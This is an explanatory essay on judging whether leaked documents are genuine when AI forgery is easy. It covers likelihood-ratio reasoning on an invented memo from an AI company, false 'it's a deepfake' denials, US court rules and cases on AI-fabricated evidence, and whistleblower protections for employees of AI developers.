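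Harris makes a similar argument in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*. People could always mislead viewers by slowing footage down, hiring a lookalike or lying about where a clip came from, so video from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while a realistic clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes may cause more false beliefs but argue that the overall threat could still be negligible.

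Relying on sources has its own risks, because a credible source can apparently make people trust what a video shows without persuading them that the video is real. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) reports an experiment with about 1,000 people. Participants rated a deepfake video as more reliable when its supposed witness seemed highly credible, but they did not think it any less likely to be a deepfake.

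Fallis's argument applies directly to documents, as the technical report shows. Rini's applies only in part, because reading a memo was never like witnessing an event, so memos had no higher status to lose. But internal documents have also discouraged lying, since a spokesperson who knows that emails may leak has a reason not to contradict them. Easy forgery could weaken that incentive.

The replies to Rini are reassuring about documents from a court file or an archive, but less so about an anonymous leak. The institution that would normally vouch for the invented memo is the company accused in it, so the recipient has to find substitutes, such as the mail server's signature, a former employee or the outside reviewer.

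Harris's 2022 paper also helps set the starting odds. He argues that the danger depends on how likely people are to make a particular fake, which depends on their motives as well as their tools. A video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician saying a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake. Similarly, people have more reason to forge a memo that would embarrass a well-known AI company than one about its parking arrangements.

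### The invented memo in numbers

Forensic laboratories weigh findings in much the same way. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published the *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) for nearly sixty laboratories, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). The ENFSI guideline tells examiners to compare two competing accounts and estimate how likely each possible finding would be under each, ideally before they examine anything. If the results are already known, someone who has not seen them can make the estimates. The recipient of the invented memo asks a colleague to make them.

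The first account is that the manager named in the memo issued it in its present form. The second is that someone else wrote or altered it, and this has to include forgers inside the company. Almost any finding would look strong if the only alternative were an outsider who knew nothing about the company, and ENFSI warns against choosing an alternative just because it gives a high ratio.

The percentages below are illustrative, not measurements. The recipient starts at odds of 1 to 9:

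| Finding | Probability if genuine | Probability if fabricated | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the memo is genuine so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file matches the company's PDFs | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| The form matches older memos | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 25% |
| The detector flags the text | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 16% |
| A former employee confirms the meeting | 50% | 10% | 5 | 48% |
| The sender supplies the signed notice | 20% | 0.4% | 50 | 98% |

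The outside reviewer's refusal to talk and the missing watermark on the screenshot are about equally likely under both accounts, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Before the notice arrives, the memo is about as likely to be fabricated as genuine. The notice raises the chance that it is genuine to 98%. If the former employee had learned of the meeting only from the leaked memo, the confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not change the odds, and the final chance would be about 90%.

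The former employee had not seen the memo, but 98% is still too high because several of the findings rule out the same people. Suppose that four in every 100 people who might forge this memo work at the company. The other 96 could hardly have obtained the signed notice, so the notice leaves only the four insiders as suspects. But an insider could also know about the meeting, copy the template and use the company's PDF software. With outsiders ruled out, those three findings barely help distinguish a genuine memo from a forged one, and their ratios fall to about 1. Only the notice and the detector's flag still count, and together they give about 76%.

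Multiplying ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the findings already included. Given the other findings, the notice raises the odds by a factor of about 3, not 50. That fits the recipient's earlier judgement that the notice only modestly supported the memo's text.

The starting odds matter as well:

| Share of similar packets that are genuine | Before the notice | After it, multiplying every ratio | After it, allowing for the overlap |
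|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 81% | 22% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% | 96% | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% | 98% | 76% |
| 1 in 5 | 68% | 99% | 87% |
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 99.8% | 97% |

Two careful people could therefore look at the same packet and disagree about whether it is probably genuine. It helps to find out whether they disagree about the findings or about how common fakes are, because only the findings are about this memo. A newsroom can better estimate how common fakes are by recording how its past tips turned out.

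### Are the numbers invented precision?

A critic could object that nobody knows whether 40% of forged files would match the company's, and that calculating from such guesses only makes them look scientific. This is a good reason not to tell anyone that the memo is "76% likely to be genuine". The table shows how much that figure changes when one assumption changes.

Missing data is a weaker reason for not doing the calculation. ENFSI allows examiners to draw on their own experience where data are missing, but they must disclose the basis for their estimates. They must also give a number instead of a word like "rare", and should test how the result changes with different numbers. An examiner who cannot estimate a ratio should not say how strong the finding is. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* notes that an expert can also report a range, such as 10 to 100. A recipient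 who writes "several strands of evidence support the memo" has also made estimates, but nobody can check them. In the invented case, writing the numbers down exposed the overlap between the findings.

ENFSI also offers a sample scale for turning ratios into words:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first account over the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | None for either |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
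| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

After allowing for overlap, the findings on the memo have a combined likelihood ratio of about 28, which is moderate support. "Moderate" describes the strength of the evidence, not the chance that the memo is genuine, which also depends on how likely that was before the findings. A ratio of 28 raises a 50% chance to 97%, but a 1% chance to only 22%.

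Examiners should therefore report how much more probable their findings are under one account than the other, and leave the starting odds to whoever has the rest of the evidence. "This match is twice as likely if the memo is genuine" does not mean "the memo is twice as likely to be genuine as forged." Confusing the two is a well-known error, and ENFSI tells examiners to keep statements of the second kind out of their reports.

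### From a genuine memo to a true claim

Even a genuine memo might be a draft that nobody acted on. The manager might have misunderstood the test, or the removal might have been an ordinary correction. ENFSI gives a similar warning about DNA. A laboratory may have overwhelming evidence that DNA on a suspect's hands came from the victim, but if the two had met socially, that evidence does little to show whether an assault took place.

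The recipient can estimate the chance that the accusation is true by adding the chance that the memo is genuine and the accusation true to the chance that the memo is fabricated and the accusation still true. Suppose the memo has an 80% chance of being genuine, and the accusation would then have a 70% chance of being true. A forger may be describing something that really happened, so suppose the accusation would have a 20% chance of being true if the memo were fabricated. The total is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%.

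This calculation also helps the recipient decide what to check next. If further tests raised the chance that the memo is genuine from 80% to 98%, the chance that the accusation is true would rise only from 60% to 69%. It would rise to 80% if the recipient instead ruled out most of the innocent explanations, so that a genuine memo would mean a true accusation 95% of the time. The recipient should therefore stop testing the PDF and look for the test logs, the ticket's history and the earlier draft.

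### How sure to be before acting

How confident the recipient needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Acting makes sense when the expected benefit of being right is greater than the expected harm of being wrong. If *p* is the chance that the claim is true, *p* × benefit must exceed (1 − *p*) × harm, so *p* must be greater than harm ÷ (harm + benefit). If a false accusation would do 19 times as much harm as a true one would do good, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%.

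These thresholds are again illustrative:

| Action | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Lowest reasonable chance | What else the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | 1 to 19 | 5% | A specific statement that someone can check safely |
| Refer the matter to a body that can demand records | 1 to 2 | 33% | The sender's agreement, and a list of records to request |
| Publish the claim | 19 to 1 | 95% | Independent support for the central claim, and the company's answer |
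| Accuse a named person of deliberate concealment | 99 to 1 | 99% | Evidence of what that person knew and intended |

Each threshold applies to the exact statement the recipient would make. "The manager hid a failed test" is less likely to be true than "the company left out a failed test", and needs more evidence, because it adds a claim about the manager's intentions.

Referral needs less certainty because a regulator with the right powers can obtain the ticket and the drafts and settle questions that a journalist can't. But the inquiry may alert the company or lead it to the sender, so the recipient should discuss both risks with the sender first. The recipient should also tell the regulator which findings are weak, so that the regulator doesn't mistake the referral for confirmation.

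A high probability is not enough for publication if it depends mainly on one finding. If someone had stolen the company's signing key, for example, the best evidence for the memo would disappear. Newton wrote that no good reporter would publish a story "based on a single document and an unknown source", a sensible rule even when the calculation gives 98%. Leaving out the company's name does not make weak evidence safe to publish, because suspicion can fall on several companies, as it did after the food-delivery hoax.

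With a 60% chance that the accusation is true, the recipient of the invented memo has good reason to keep investigating and could justify a referral, but publishing the accusation would be premature.

### Wording for an unresolved result

Many investigations end without an answer, and the usual phrases for this are unclear. "We could not verify the memo" might mean that the checks gave mixed results or that nobody made any. "The memo is consistent with the company's documents" is just as unhelpful, because a good forgery would be consistent with them too. A useful statement gives both accounts, says how strongly the findings favour one of them and names the evidence that could change the result. For the invented memo, the recipient might write:

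> We compared two possibilities: that the manager named in the memo issued it in this form, and that someone else wrote or altered it. Our findings moderately support the first. Most of that support comes from one email, which a forger inside the company could also have obtained. We have not established whether the company removed a failed test, or why. The test logs, the ticket's history or an earlier draft of the report could change our view.

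This version is for the recipient's own file. Any version shared outside should leave out the email, which could help the company identify the sender. If the findings had favoured neither account, the recipient could have used ENFSI's wording for a ratio of 1, which is that the findings "provide no assistance in addressing the issue". ENFSI also warns that readers may take "weak support" for an account as evidence against it, which is another reason to name both accounts.

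The recipient should tell the sender the result too, in plainer words: "We couldn't establish what happened, but we haven't concluded that the memo is fake." A sender told only that the recipient won't publish may assume that nobody believed them and destroy the evidence that could have settled the question.

The company now holds the records that matter most. The recipient discusses the risk with the sender, then sends the company the questions written earlier.

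## When the accused says a genuine document is fake

One of the easiest ways for the company to answer the recipient's questions is to say that somebody made the evidence with AI. If the evidence is forged, the recipient needs to hear that. If it is genuine, the company is seeking the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who introduced the term, argued in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that this benefit grows as the public learns about fakes. People who have heard many warnings about forged recordings more readily believe someone who disowns a real one.

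A false denial isn't always a lie. A spokesperson may never have seen the document, and the contractor who told The Intercept that a report it had obtained on Russian hacking was fake had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Checking the claims in a denial is more useful than guessing why someone made it.

### Whether crying fake works

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants learned about a real political scandal through text or video, then saw a response the researchers had written for the politician. Some responses falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. For comparison, the researchers also tested an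 apology and silence.

When the scandal was reported in text, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician across party lines, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They had little effect when the scandal was reported on video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

In experiments, calling genuine evidence fake worked better against text than video, which is a problem because most leaked evidence is text. Video may not keep its advantage, because the experiments predate widely available, convincing AI video, and participants in Wang and colleagues' study were too ready to dismiss genuine clips. The size of the effect for companies is unknown, and they may lack the loyal supporters who want to believe a politician's denial. Participants in the experiments also couldn't investigate the denial, and being able to do so is the recipient's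 main advantage.

### Bare denials and checkable ones

A general denial such as "That memo is an AI fake", like those made during the food-delivery hoax, gives the recipient nothing to test. The recipient can check a specific objection, such as "The manager named in that memo left the company in February".

Suppose that 50% of companies facing a genuine memo would issue a bare denial, compared with 40% of those facing a forged one. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so a bare denial would raise the hypothetical memo's chance of being genuine from 76% to about 80%, which is too small a change to matter. Now suppose that 10% of companies facing a genuine memo would name a specific defect, compared with 25% of those facing a forgery, because a falsely accused company usually has records that expose the fake. The ratio is 0.4, and the chance falls from 76% to about 55% before anyone has checked the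 defect. The chance may fall much further if the defect turns out to be real, but if the company invented it, the recipient has caught the company in a false statement.

The right reply depends on what the company says:

| The company's answer | The recipient's reply |
|---|---|
| "It's an AI fake." | Ask which statements are false and which records show it. |
| "A detector rated it 98% likely to be AI." | Ask how the same detector rates genuine memos from that office, and whether the manager uses a chatbot. |
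| "The manager was on leave that day." | Look for outside evidence of where the manager was, and ask whether the manager was working remotely. |
| "We changed that template in March." | Compare dated memos from before and after March that came from somewhere else. |
| "The real memo says something different." | Ask for the original and its version history. |
| "We planted it to catch a leaker." | Ask for records of the plan made before the leak. |
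| "We can't comment until you send us the file." | Describe the allegation in more detail, but keep the file. |

The last answer is often reasonable, because a company can hardly find a defect in a document it hasn't seen. But sending the file could expose the source. One compromise is to have an examiner whom both sides trust compare the memo with the company's records without giving the company a copy.

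Denying the document can also distract from the accusation. The company might truthfully say that the memo is a forgery without saying whether it removed a failed test. The recipient should ask about the document and the event separately, and any published article should state which of the two the company denied.

### A denial that was itself forged

Someone other than the accused can also invent a denial. On 2 April 2026 an X user posted a screenshot of what looked like an entry on Anthropic's Claude blog. A longer version, titled "We Leaked Nothing: An Exercise in Controlled Chaos", appeared on Reddit the same day. It claimed that the nearly 3,000 files *Fortune* had reported on in March were fakes that Anthropic had planted in an unsecured system. According to the post, the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which had leaked on 31 March, was also a planted fake,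 and the whole affair was an April Fools' joke.

Thompson (2026), in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'*, could not find where the text came from and asked Anthropic. The company replied that a release of Claude Code had included some internal source code because of "human error". Anthropic had also sent a copyright request asking GitHub, a code-sharing website, to remove the leaked code. The magazine PCMag reported on that request on 1 April, the day before the screenshot appeared on X.

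Anthropic's statement is credible partly because it was embarrassing. This was the company's second leak in under a week, and a clever prank would have been a more flattering explanation. The takedown request is better evidence because Anthropic made it before the screenshot circulated on X. The request doesn't prove that the code was real, since a company can also own the copyright in fake code, but a company that had planted the code as bait would have had little reason to ask GitHub to remove it.

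Both pieces of evidence concern the source code, so they don't settle whether the 3,000 files were planted. The best evidence that they weren't is that Anthropic had already acknowledged the exposure to *Fortune* and soon afterwards announced the model that the forged post called fictional.

The forged post contained convincing details, such as an apology to the researchers at Cambridge and LayerX who had studied the files. *Fortune* had already published those affiliations, so the forger needed no inside knowledge. A recipient who sees a denial or a confession online should look for it on the company's own website and confirm it with the press office, using contact details found independently.

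### What American courts require

Courts face the same denials. In American federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a document to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party says it is. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the document genuine, and does not have to believe that it is. If a jury could, the jury normally decides. Testimony from a witness who recognises the document, or the voice on a recording, is often enough. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this standard as low.

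The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafts changes to the rules of evidence. Its reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, collected recent cases in which someone called evidence a deepfake. The courts handled them in different ways.

In *State v. Amyda*, a 2026 Iowa sexual abuse case, the defendant said that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The appeals court held that circumstantial evidence had authenticated the video and that he had pointed to nothing that supported his theory. "Bare conjecture is not enough", it wrote. But it treated the deepfake claim as a question of how much weight the video deserved, and he had been able to argue at trial, without any support, that the video was fake. A weak denial can therefore influence a jury even if it fails to keep the evidence out.

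New York's highest court was more sceptical of video in *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), a family court case in which videos appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The judges held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The furniture in the footage matched the real room, but the majority gave that little weight because forgers usually start with genuine pictures of real places. The majority also noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills.

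The majority was right about the furniture, since a forger with access can include a matching room just as they can include a real ticket number in a memo. The dissenting judges were more persuasive about the consequences. They warned that anyone could now say "deepfake" without evidence and force the other side to disprove it, perhaps by hiring an expert.

A specific complaint gives a court something to examine. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a Nevada case, a man suing over a confrontation with casino security said that someone had inserted words he never spoke into the recordings. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police and the casino's owner supplied sworn statements that the files were in their original form, and the owner added a report from a forensic analyst. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. Because the plaintiff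 was asking for relief over altered evidence, he had to prove the alteration, a heavier burden than someone faces when only objecting to an exhibit.

*Burnley v. Valentin*, a Virginia dispute over a recorded telephone call, shows the weakness of the ordinary test for authenticating recordings. The defendant said the voice was a deepfake, but after a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Capra objects that a good voice clone would fool such a witness.

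Courts have caught fakes too. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, the Californian case mentioned earlier, the plaintiffs in a housing case submitted two videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine video of the same person. The accent, pauses and gestures differed, and the mouth did not move in time with the words. According to an NBC News report that Capra quotes, metadata also showed that an iPhone 6 recorded one of the videos, although the plaintiffs' account required features found only on an iPhone 15 or later. The judge dismissed the whole case in 2025 as a penalty.

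These fakes were poor, and detecting them depended on having a genuine recording of the same person for comparison, much as a recipient can compare a suspect memo with genuine ones. The judge also suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them.

### The two steps in draft Rule 901(c)

Since 2023 the committee has worked on a possible new rule for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. Draft Rule 901(c) has two steps:

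1. The party who calls an item an AI fabrication must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Simply saying "deepfake" doesn't start an inquiry.
2. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step raises the standard. Suppose a judge thinks a memo has a 30% chance of being genuine but accepts that a reasonable jury could disagree. The jury would see the memo under the present rule, but under the draft the judge would exclude it once the other side had met the first step. If the judge puts the chance at 60%, the jury sees the memo under either rule, and the other side can still argue that it is fake. According to the committee's draft note, a witness who recognises the item would not ordinarily satisfy the second step.

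The draft covers documents as well as recordings, but it is an awkward fit for documents because the challenger has to show that generative AI fabricated the item. The rule therefore applies to a forged memo if a chatbot wrote it, but not if a forger typed the same words without AI. The recipient often can't tell which happened. A detector's flag should not satisfy the first step by itself, since detectors can also flag genuine memos.

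Capra has also proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, as Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports. They are:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or signs of compression
- a copy offered without the native file
- gaps in the chain of custody that give someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its timing
- known use of generative AI by the party offering the item
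- independent evidence that contradicts it

This list is sensible for a security video that a company has kept on its own server. A genuine leak is much more likely to show the listed features, because a careful source strips metadata, sends a screenshot instead of an export and leaves no record of who held the file. The invented packet has three of them: the PDF's creation time is four days later than the memo's date, the chat has no native file, and the custody log starts only when the material reached the recipient. All three have innocent explanations, which a judge would need to hear before treating the features as evidence of forgery.

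### How often judges meet the problem

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026 to find out whether a rule was needed. It received 931 responses (45%). Fifteen judges said someone in their cases had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one such challenge in the previous two years, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four.

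| | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Required, or would require, some initial evidence from the challenger | 47% | 82% |
| Wanted the rules changed | 33% | 55% |

The first column is based on only 17 answers from one group and 15 from the other, so the difference between the groups may mean little. The 17 include two judges who skipped the question about whether they had encountered a challenge.

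The count of fifteen could be too high or too low. The researchers could trace only four of the cases the judges mentioned. In one, the expert's report on the video arrived too late for the court to consider. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip, which is hardly a deepfake. In a third, the court's records contain no trace of the dispute.

In the fourth and most serious incident, a federal informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why in the court record. The details came out only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa rightly points out that nobody has shown that AI made the recordings. The incident still shows that counts of fakes based on court rulings can miss some, because no judge ever ruled on whether this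 evidence was authentic.

The survey's biggest gap for documents is that it covered only photographs, video and audio. A judge who had dealt with disputed emails or contracts, but no disputed images or recordings, would have answered no. The survey also counted challenges, which include false claims that genuine evidence is fake and exclude fakes that nobody questioned. It left out state courts, where family disputes give people obvious reasons to fabricate messages.

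Other evidence suggests that the omission matters. Capra quotes a Forbes article saying that McLarens, a British firm that assesses insurance claims, reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023. These were suspicions, and the firm may also have started looking harder. The US Justice Department has prepared a broader survey of administrative law judges, who hear disputes over matters such as government benefits. One of its officials told the committee that claimants may use AI, or just Microsoft Word, to make false reports.

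### Why the committee has waited

The committee had already declined to publish the draft for comment in 2025, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. At its meeting on 7 May 2026, it again decided against proposing an amendment for now, citing the survey and the small number of court examples, but kept the draft ready in case the problem grew. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, told the meeting that even a draft published that summer could not take effect before December 2028.

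The committee then met with outside experts in Boston on 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the lawyers' group LCJ, describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether this draft and a related one on AI output were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people could not distinguish the newest AI media from authentic material.

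The draft was still unapproved when the committee met. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, partly over concerns about the burden on litigators. Ontario is moving faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's draft civil rules cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the responsible committee expected to have the text in November.

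### Whether a new rule would help

Much of the American disagreement is about whether AI fakes differ enough from older forgeries to need their own rule. One committee member said that judges had long handled hard-to-detect forgeries and that knowingly presenting fake evidence is already a crime. Furman answered that AI fakes are easy to make, hard to spot and particularly influential when jurors can see or hear them. His last reason is weaker for an office memo, but the first two still apply.

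The evidence scholar Ed Cheng thinks jurors will adjust without a new rule. If fakes become common, he expects jurors to stop trusting recordings on their own and to consider who presented them, as they do with testimony. Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for years before that happened, and would still need to distinguish real recordings from fake ones afterwards. Like Harris's similar argument about video, Cheng's offers little reassurance about an anonymous leak.

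It is also unclear how much the first step would discourage empty denials. Furman suggested a defendant might satisfy it with a sworn statement that he was not the person in a video. Capra said a judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. If it were enough, a manager could trigger the second step by swearing that he never wrote the memo. Even then the rule would have some value, because lying under oath exposes the manager to prosecution, which lying in a press release usually doesn't. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, feared the rule might instead encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely.

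Shapiro also asked how anyone could meet the first step if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that evidence outside the image, such as which device the item came from, could be enough. That is a good answer, and judges can help obtain such evidence. Their main advantage is the power to hold a hearing and order people to produce records. Capra also expects them to become better than jurors at recognising fakes because they see more cases, but legal training gave no advantage in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

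For leaked documents, the first step, requiring a reason before an inquiry, is easier to defend than the second. It would have stopped the unsupported argument in *Amyda* from getting as far as it did, if judges also prevented lawyers from repeating it to the jury. Judges already have some power to prevent this. The draft note cites a federal appeal court that approved excluding a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected it to his own case. The second step would keep out more forgeries, but also genuine leaks whose sources had to hide the file's history.

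### Who can afford to prove it

The cost of proof may decide some disputes before a judge considers the evidence. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports critics' concern that expensive experts would create an "uneven playing field" for people with few resources. The critics were discussing Rule 707, a related draft rule on AI output, but the same problem arises when a party has to pay someone to authenticate a file. In *DeMissie*, the casino's owner could supply a forensic report, and the man suing it offered no rebuttal. The owner may well have been right, but a person with a genuine complaint and no money for an analyst could have lost in the same way.

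Brinsa argues that whoever holds a file's history will have the advantage as it becomes harder to authenticate a file from the file alone. In a dispute over a company memo, the company nearly always holds that history.

Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner, writes in the Forbes article that examining the original phone or computer is the only consistently reliable way to authenticate a disputed picture. An examiner can check whether other records on the device are consistent with the file. For example, a screenshot of a message is probably fake if the phone's message database has no matching entry. But an anonymous source can't hand over a work laptop without giving up anonymity, and the company may own the laptop.

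It therefore matters who has to pay first. If a bare denial is enough to require an expert, as the dissenting judges in *M.S.* feared, a rich opponent can make genuine evidence too expensive to use. Draft Rule 901(c) would protect a poorer party at the first step, but leave that party with the harder task if the opponent could pay for a plausible challenge. Parties to a lawsuit, unlike newsrooms, can demand relevant documents from each other, and if the company has to produce its own copy of the memo, it can hardly keep calling the leaked one a fake.

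### The company's reply

In the invented case, the recipient first asks the company about test results left out of its last three reports. The company replies, "Our reports are accurate. We are aware that AI-generated material about our safety work is circulating."

In its reply, the company mentions AI-generated material, though nobody had asked about it. The company may have learned of the leak, or it may use the same sentence for every awkward question. The recipient gives the mention no weight. The company does not call any particular document false or say whether it left out a result.

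The recipient writes back to ask what material the company means, how it knows that AI made it, and whether the company left out any test result, for whatever reason. The company declines to add anything. The recipient records the response as a bare denial and does not change the estimates, then asks the sender whether they would agree to a referral to a body that can demand the test logs.

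## Whistleblower protection and disclosures from AI companies

Before agreeing to a referral, the sender of the invented memo needs to know what could happen to them if someone else forged it. Whistleblower laws in Europe and the United States generally require people to reasonably believe an accusation when they report it, not to prove it first. That belief can be reasonable even if it rests on a document that later turns out to be fake.

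### What the law asks

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for whistleblower law in member countries. People qualify for protection if they learned of a breach of EU law through their work and had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it. This can include contractors, suppliers, former employees, job applicants, and people who report anonymously but whose employer later identifies them. The preamble also includes people who raise reasonable suspicions without positive evidence. It excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" and treats the person's motives as irrelevant.

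The main American laws use a similar standard but cover narrower subjects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who reasonably believe they are reporting fraud against shareholders or a breach of securities rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Neither law is about unsafe AI, so an employee could rely on either one only if hiding a failed test might also have misled investors.

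California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses the same standard for employees of companies that train the most powerful AI models.

Whether a whistleblower's belief is reasonable depends on what they knew. An employee who finds a forged memo in the company's own document system, under the manager's name, has good grounds to believe it, while one who gets the same memo from a stranger online and checks nothing has much weaker grounds. As forgery gets easier, courts may expect people to check more before they rely on a file from an unknown source.

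### Honest mistakes and deliberate forgeries

Someone who passes on a fabricated file keeps their protection under the Directive if they reasonably believed the file was genuine. The company can still use any remedies national law gives to those harmed by inaccurate reports. A whistleblower who later discovers the forgery should tell the recipient at once, because continuing to vouch for the file would no longer be an honest mistake.

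Someone who fabricates the file gets no such protection. The Directive requires member countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation for any resulting damage. In the United States, knowingly giving a forged document to a federal agency can be a crime.

The case is harder when an employee really saw the failed test but had a chatbot write a replacement for the memo. Presenting the replacement as the company's memo would mislead the recipient. The employee would probably lose protection, at least for the memo, and the company would have a defensible reason to dismiss them. The forgery is also unnecessary, because the law doesn't require a document. "I saw the results on 4 March and have no copy" is an honest report, and a regulator can act on it. Recipients should tell sources this early, before anyone is tempted to fabricate a document.

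### When the company accuses the whistleblower of forgery

A company might dismiss a genuine whistleblower and give forgery of a document as the reason. Under the Directive, the whistleblower must show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The law then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. An employer that cited forgery as its reason would therefore need evidence that the whistleblower forged the document, and a detector's score would be poor evidence.

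SB 53 requires slightly more of the employee, who must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

These rules decide who has to prove the reason for a dismissal. They don't establish whether the memo is authentic, and they help only after the harm has happened. The California Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a large AI developer. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, which may cost the company more, but a lawsuit can take years.

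### What a whistleblower can keep

The preamble to the EU Directive gives immunity to whistleblowers who copy documents they can lawfully open, or remove them from the premises, even if their contracts forbid it. Whistleblowers who read a colleague's emails or files outside their normal work can also be exempt from civil and employment liability. National criminal law still governs hacking and physical trespass. The protection covers only what the person reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach, so copying one memo is much safer than copying the whole folder.

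American law is less predictable. Courts tend to consider how an employee obtained the documents, how many they took and whether they needed them. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

If a lawyer agrees that it is safe, the most useful things to keep are:

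- the original file or email, not just a screenshot
- a dated note of what the person saw, who else was there and where the company stores the records
- the reasons they believed the document, including anything they did to check it
- a copy of their report and any acknowledgement, since they may have to prove that they made one

A note of where the records are kept may be more useful than extra copies, because a regulator can demand a document if it knows the title, the date and the system that holds it. The note can contain confidential information, so it needs the same care as a copied document.

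Legal advice should come before any of this, because the wrong order can remove the protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. An employee who goes to the Attorney General is in a much stronger position than one who takes the same memo to a newspaper. The Directive protects people who go public in three situations:

- they reported to an authority, which took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases
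- they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public
- they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of working, for example because someone might destroy the evidence

Some European countries have separate rules for people who speak to the press. A journalist or regulator who receives a disclosure shouldn't give the source legal advice, because the journalist wants the story and the regulator wants the evidence. The source needs a lawyer who represents only them. The lawyer can also hold the file and submit the report without naming the source.

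### How reporters have supported anonymous disclosures

AIWI classed 16 of its 30 selected anonymous cases as concerning AI safety. It has published summaries of 16 cases, though a few have little to do with safety, such as one about slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

In eight of the 16 summaries, reporters had spoken to at least three people. One story about xAI drew on more than 30 current and former workers. Five summaries mention internal documents or screenshots, but only one, about Meta, notes that the company confirmed a document. Reporters therefore usually relied on several people agreeing, sometimes with supporting documents.

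The summary closest to the invented case concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 eight people familiar with its testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. METR, an outside organisation that worked with OpenAI on testing, corroborated the account. Its support was valuable because it had its own experience of the testing and did not rely on the eight people's word. The outside reviewer in the invented case could provide the same kind of corroboration.

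AIWI's cases can't show how often anonymous disclosures are true. AIWI, which argues for stronger whistleblower protection, chose the cases, and editors had already found every one convincing. The cases exclude tips that reporters rejected, rightly or wrongly.

### A document the company confirmed

In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described internal rules on what Meta's chatbots could say, which allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Global News's copy of the article, the document was titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. AIWI says the document was 200 pages long and came from one anonymous employee.

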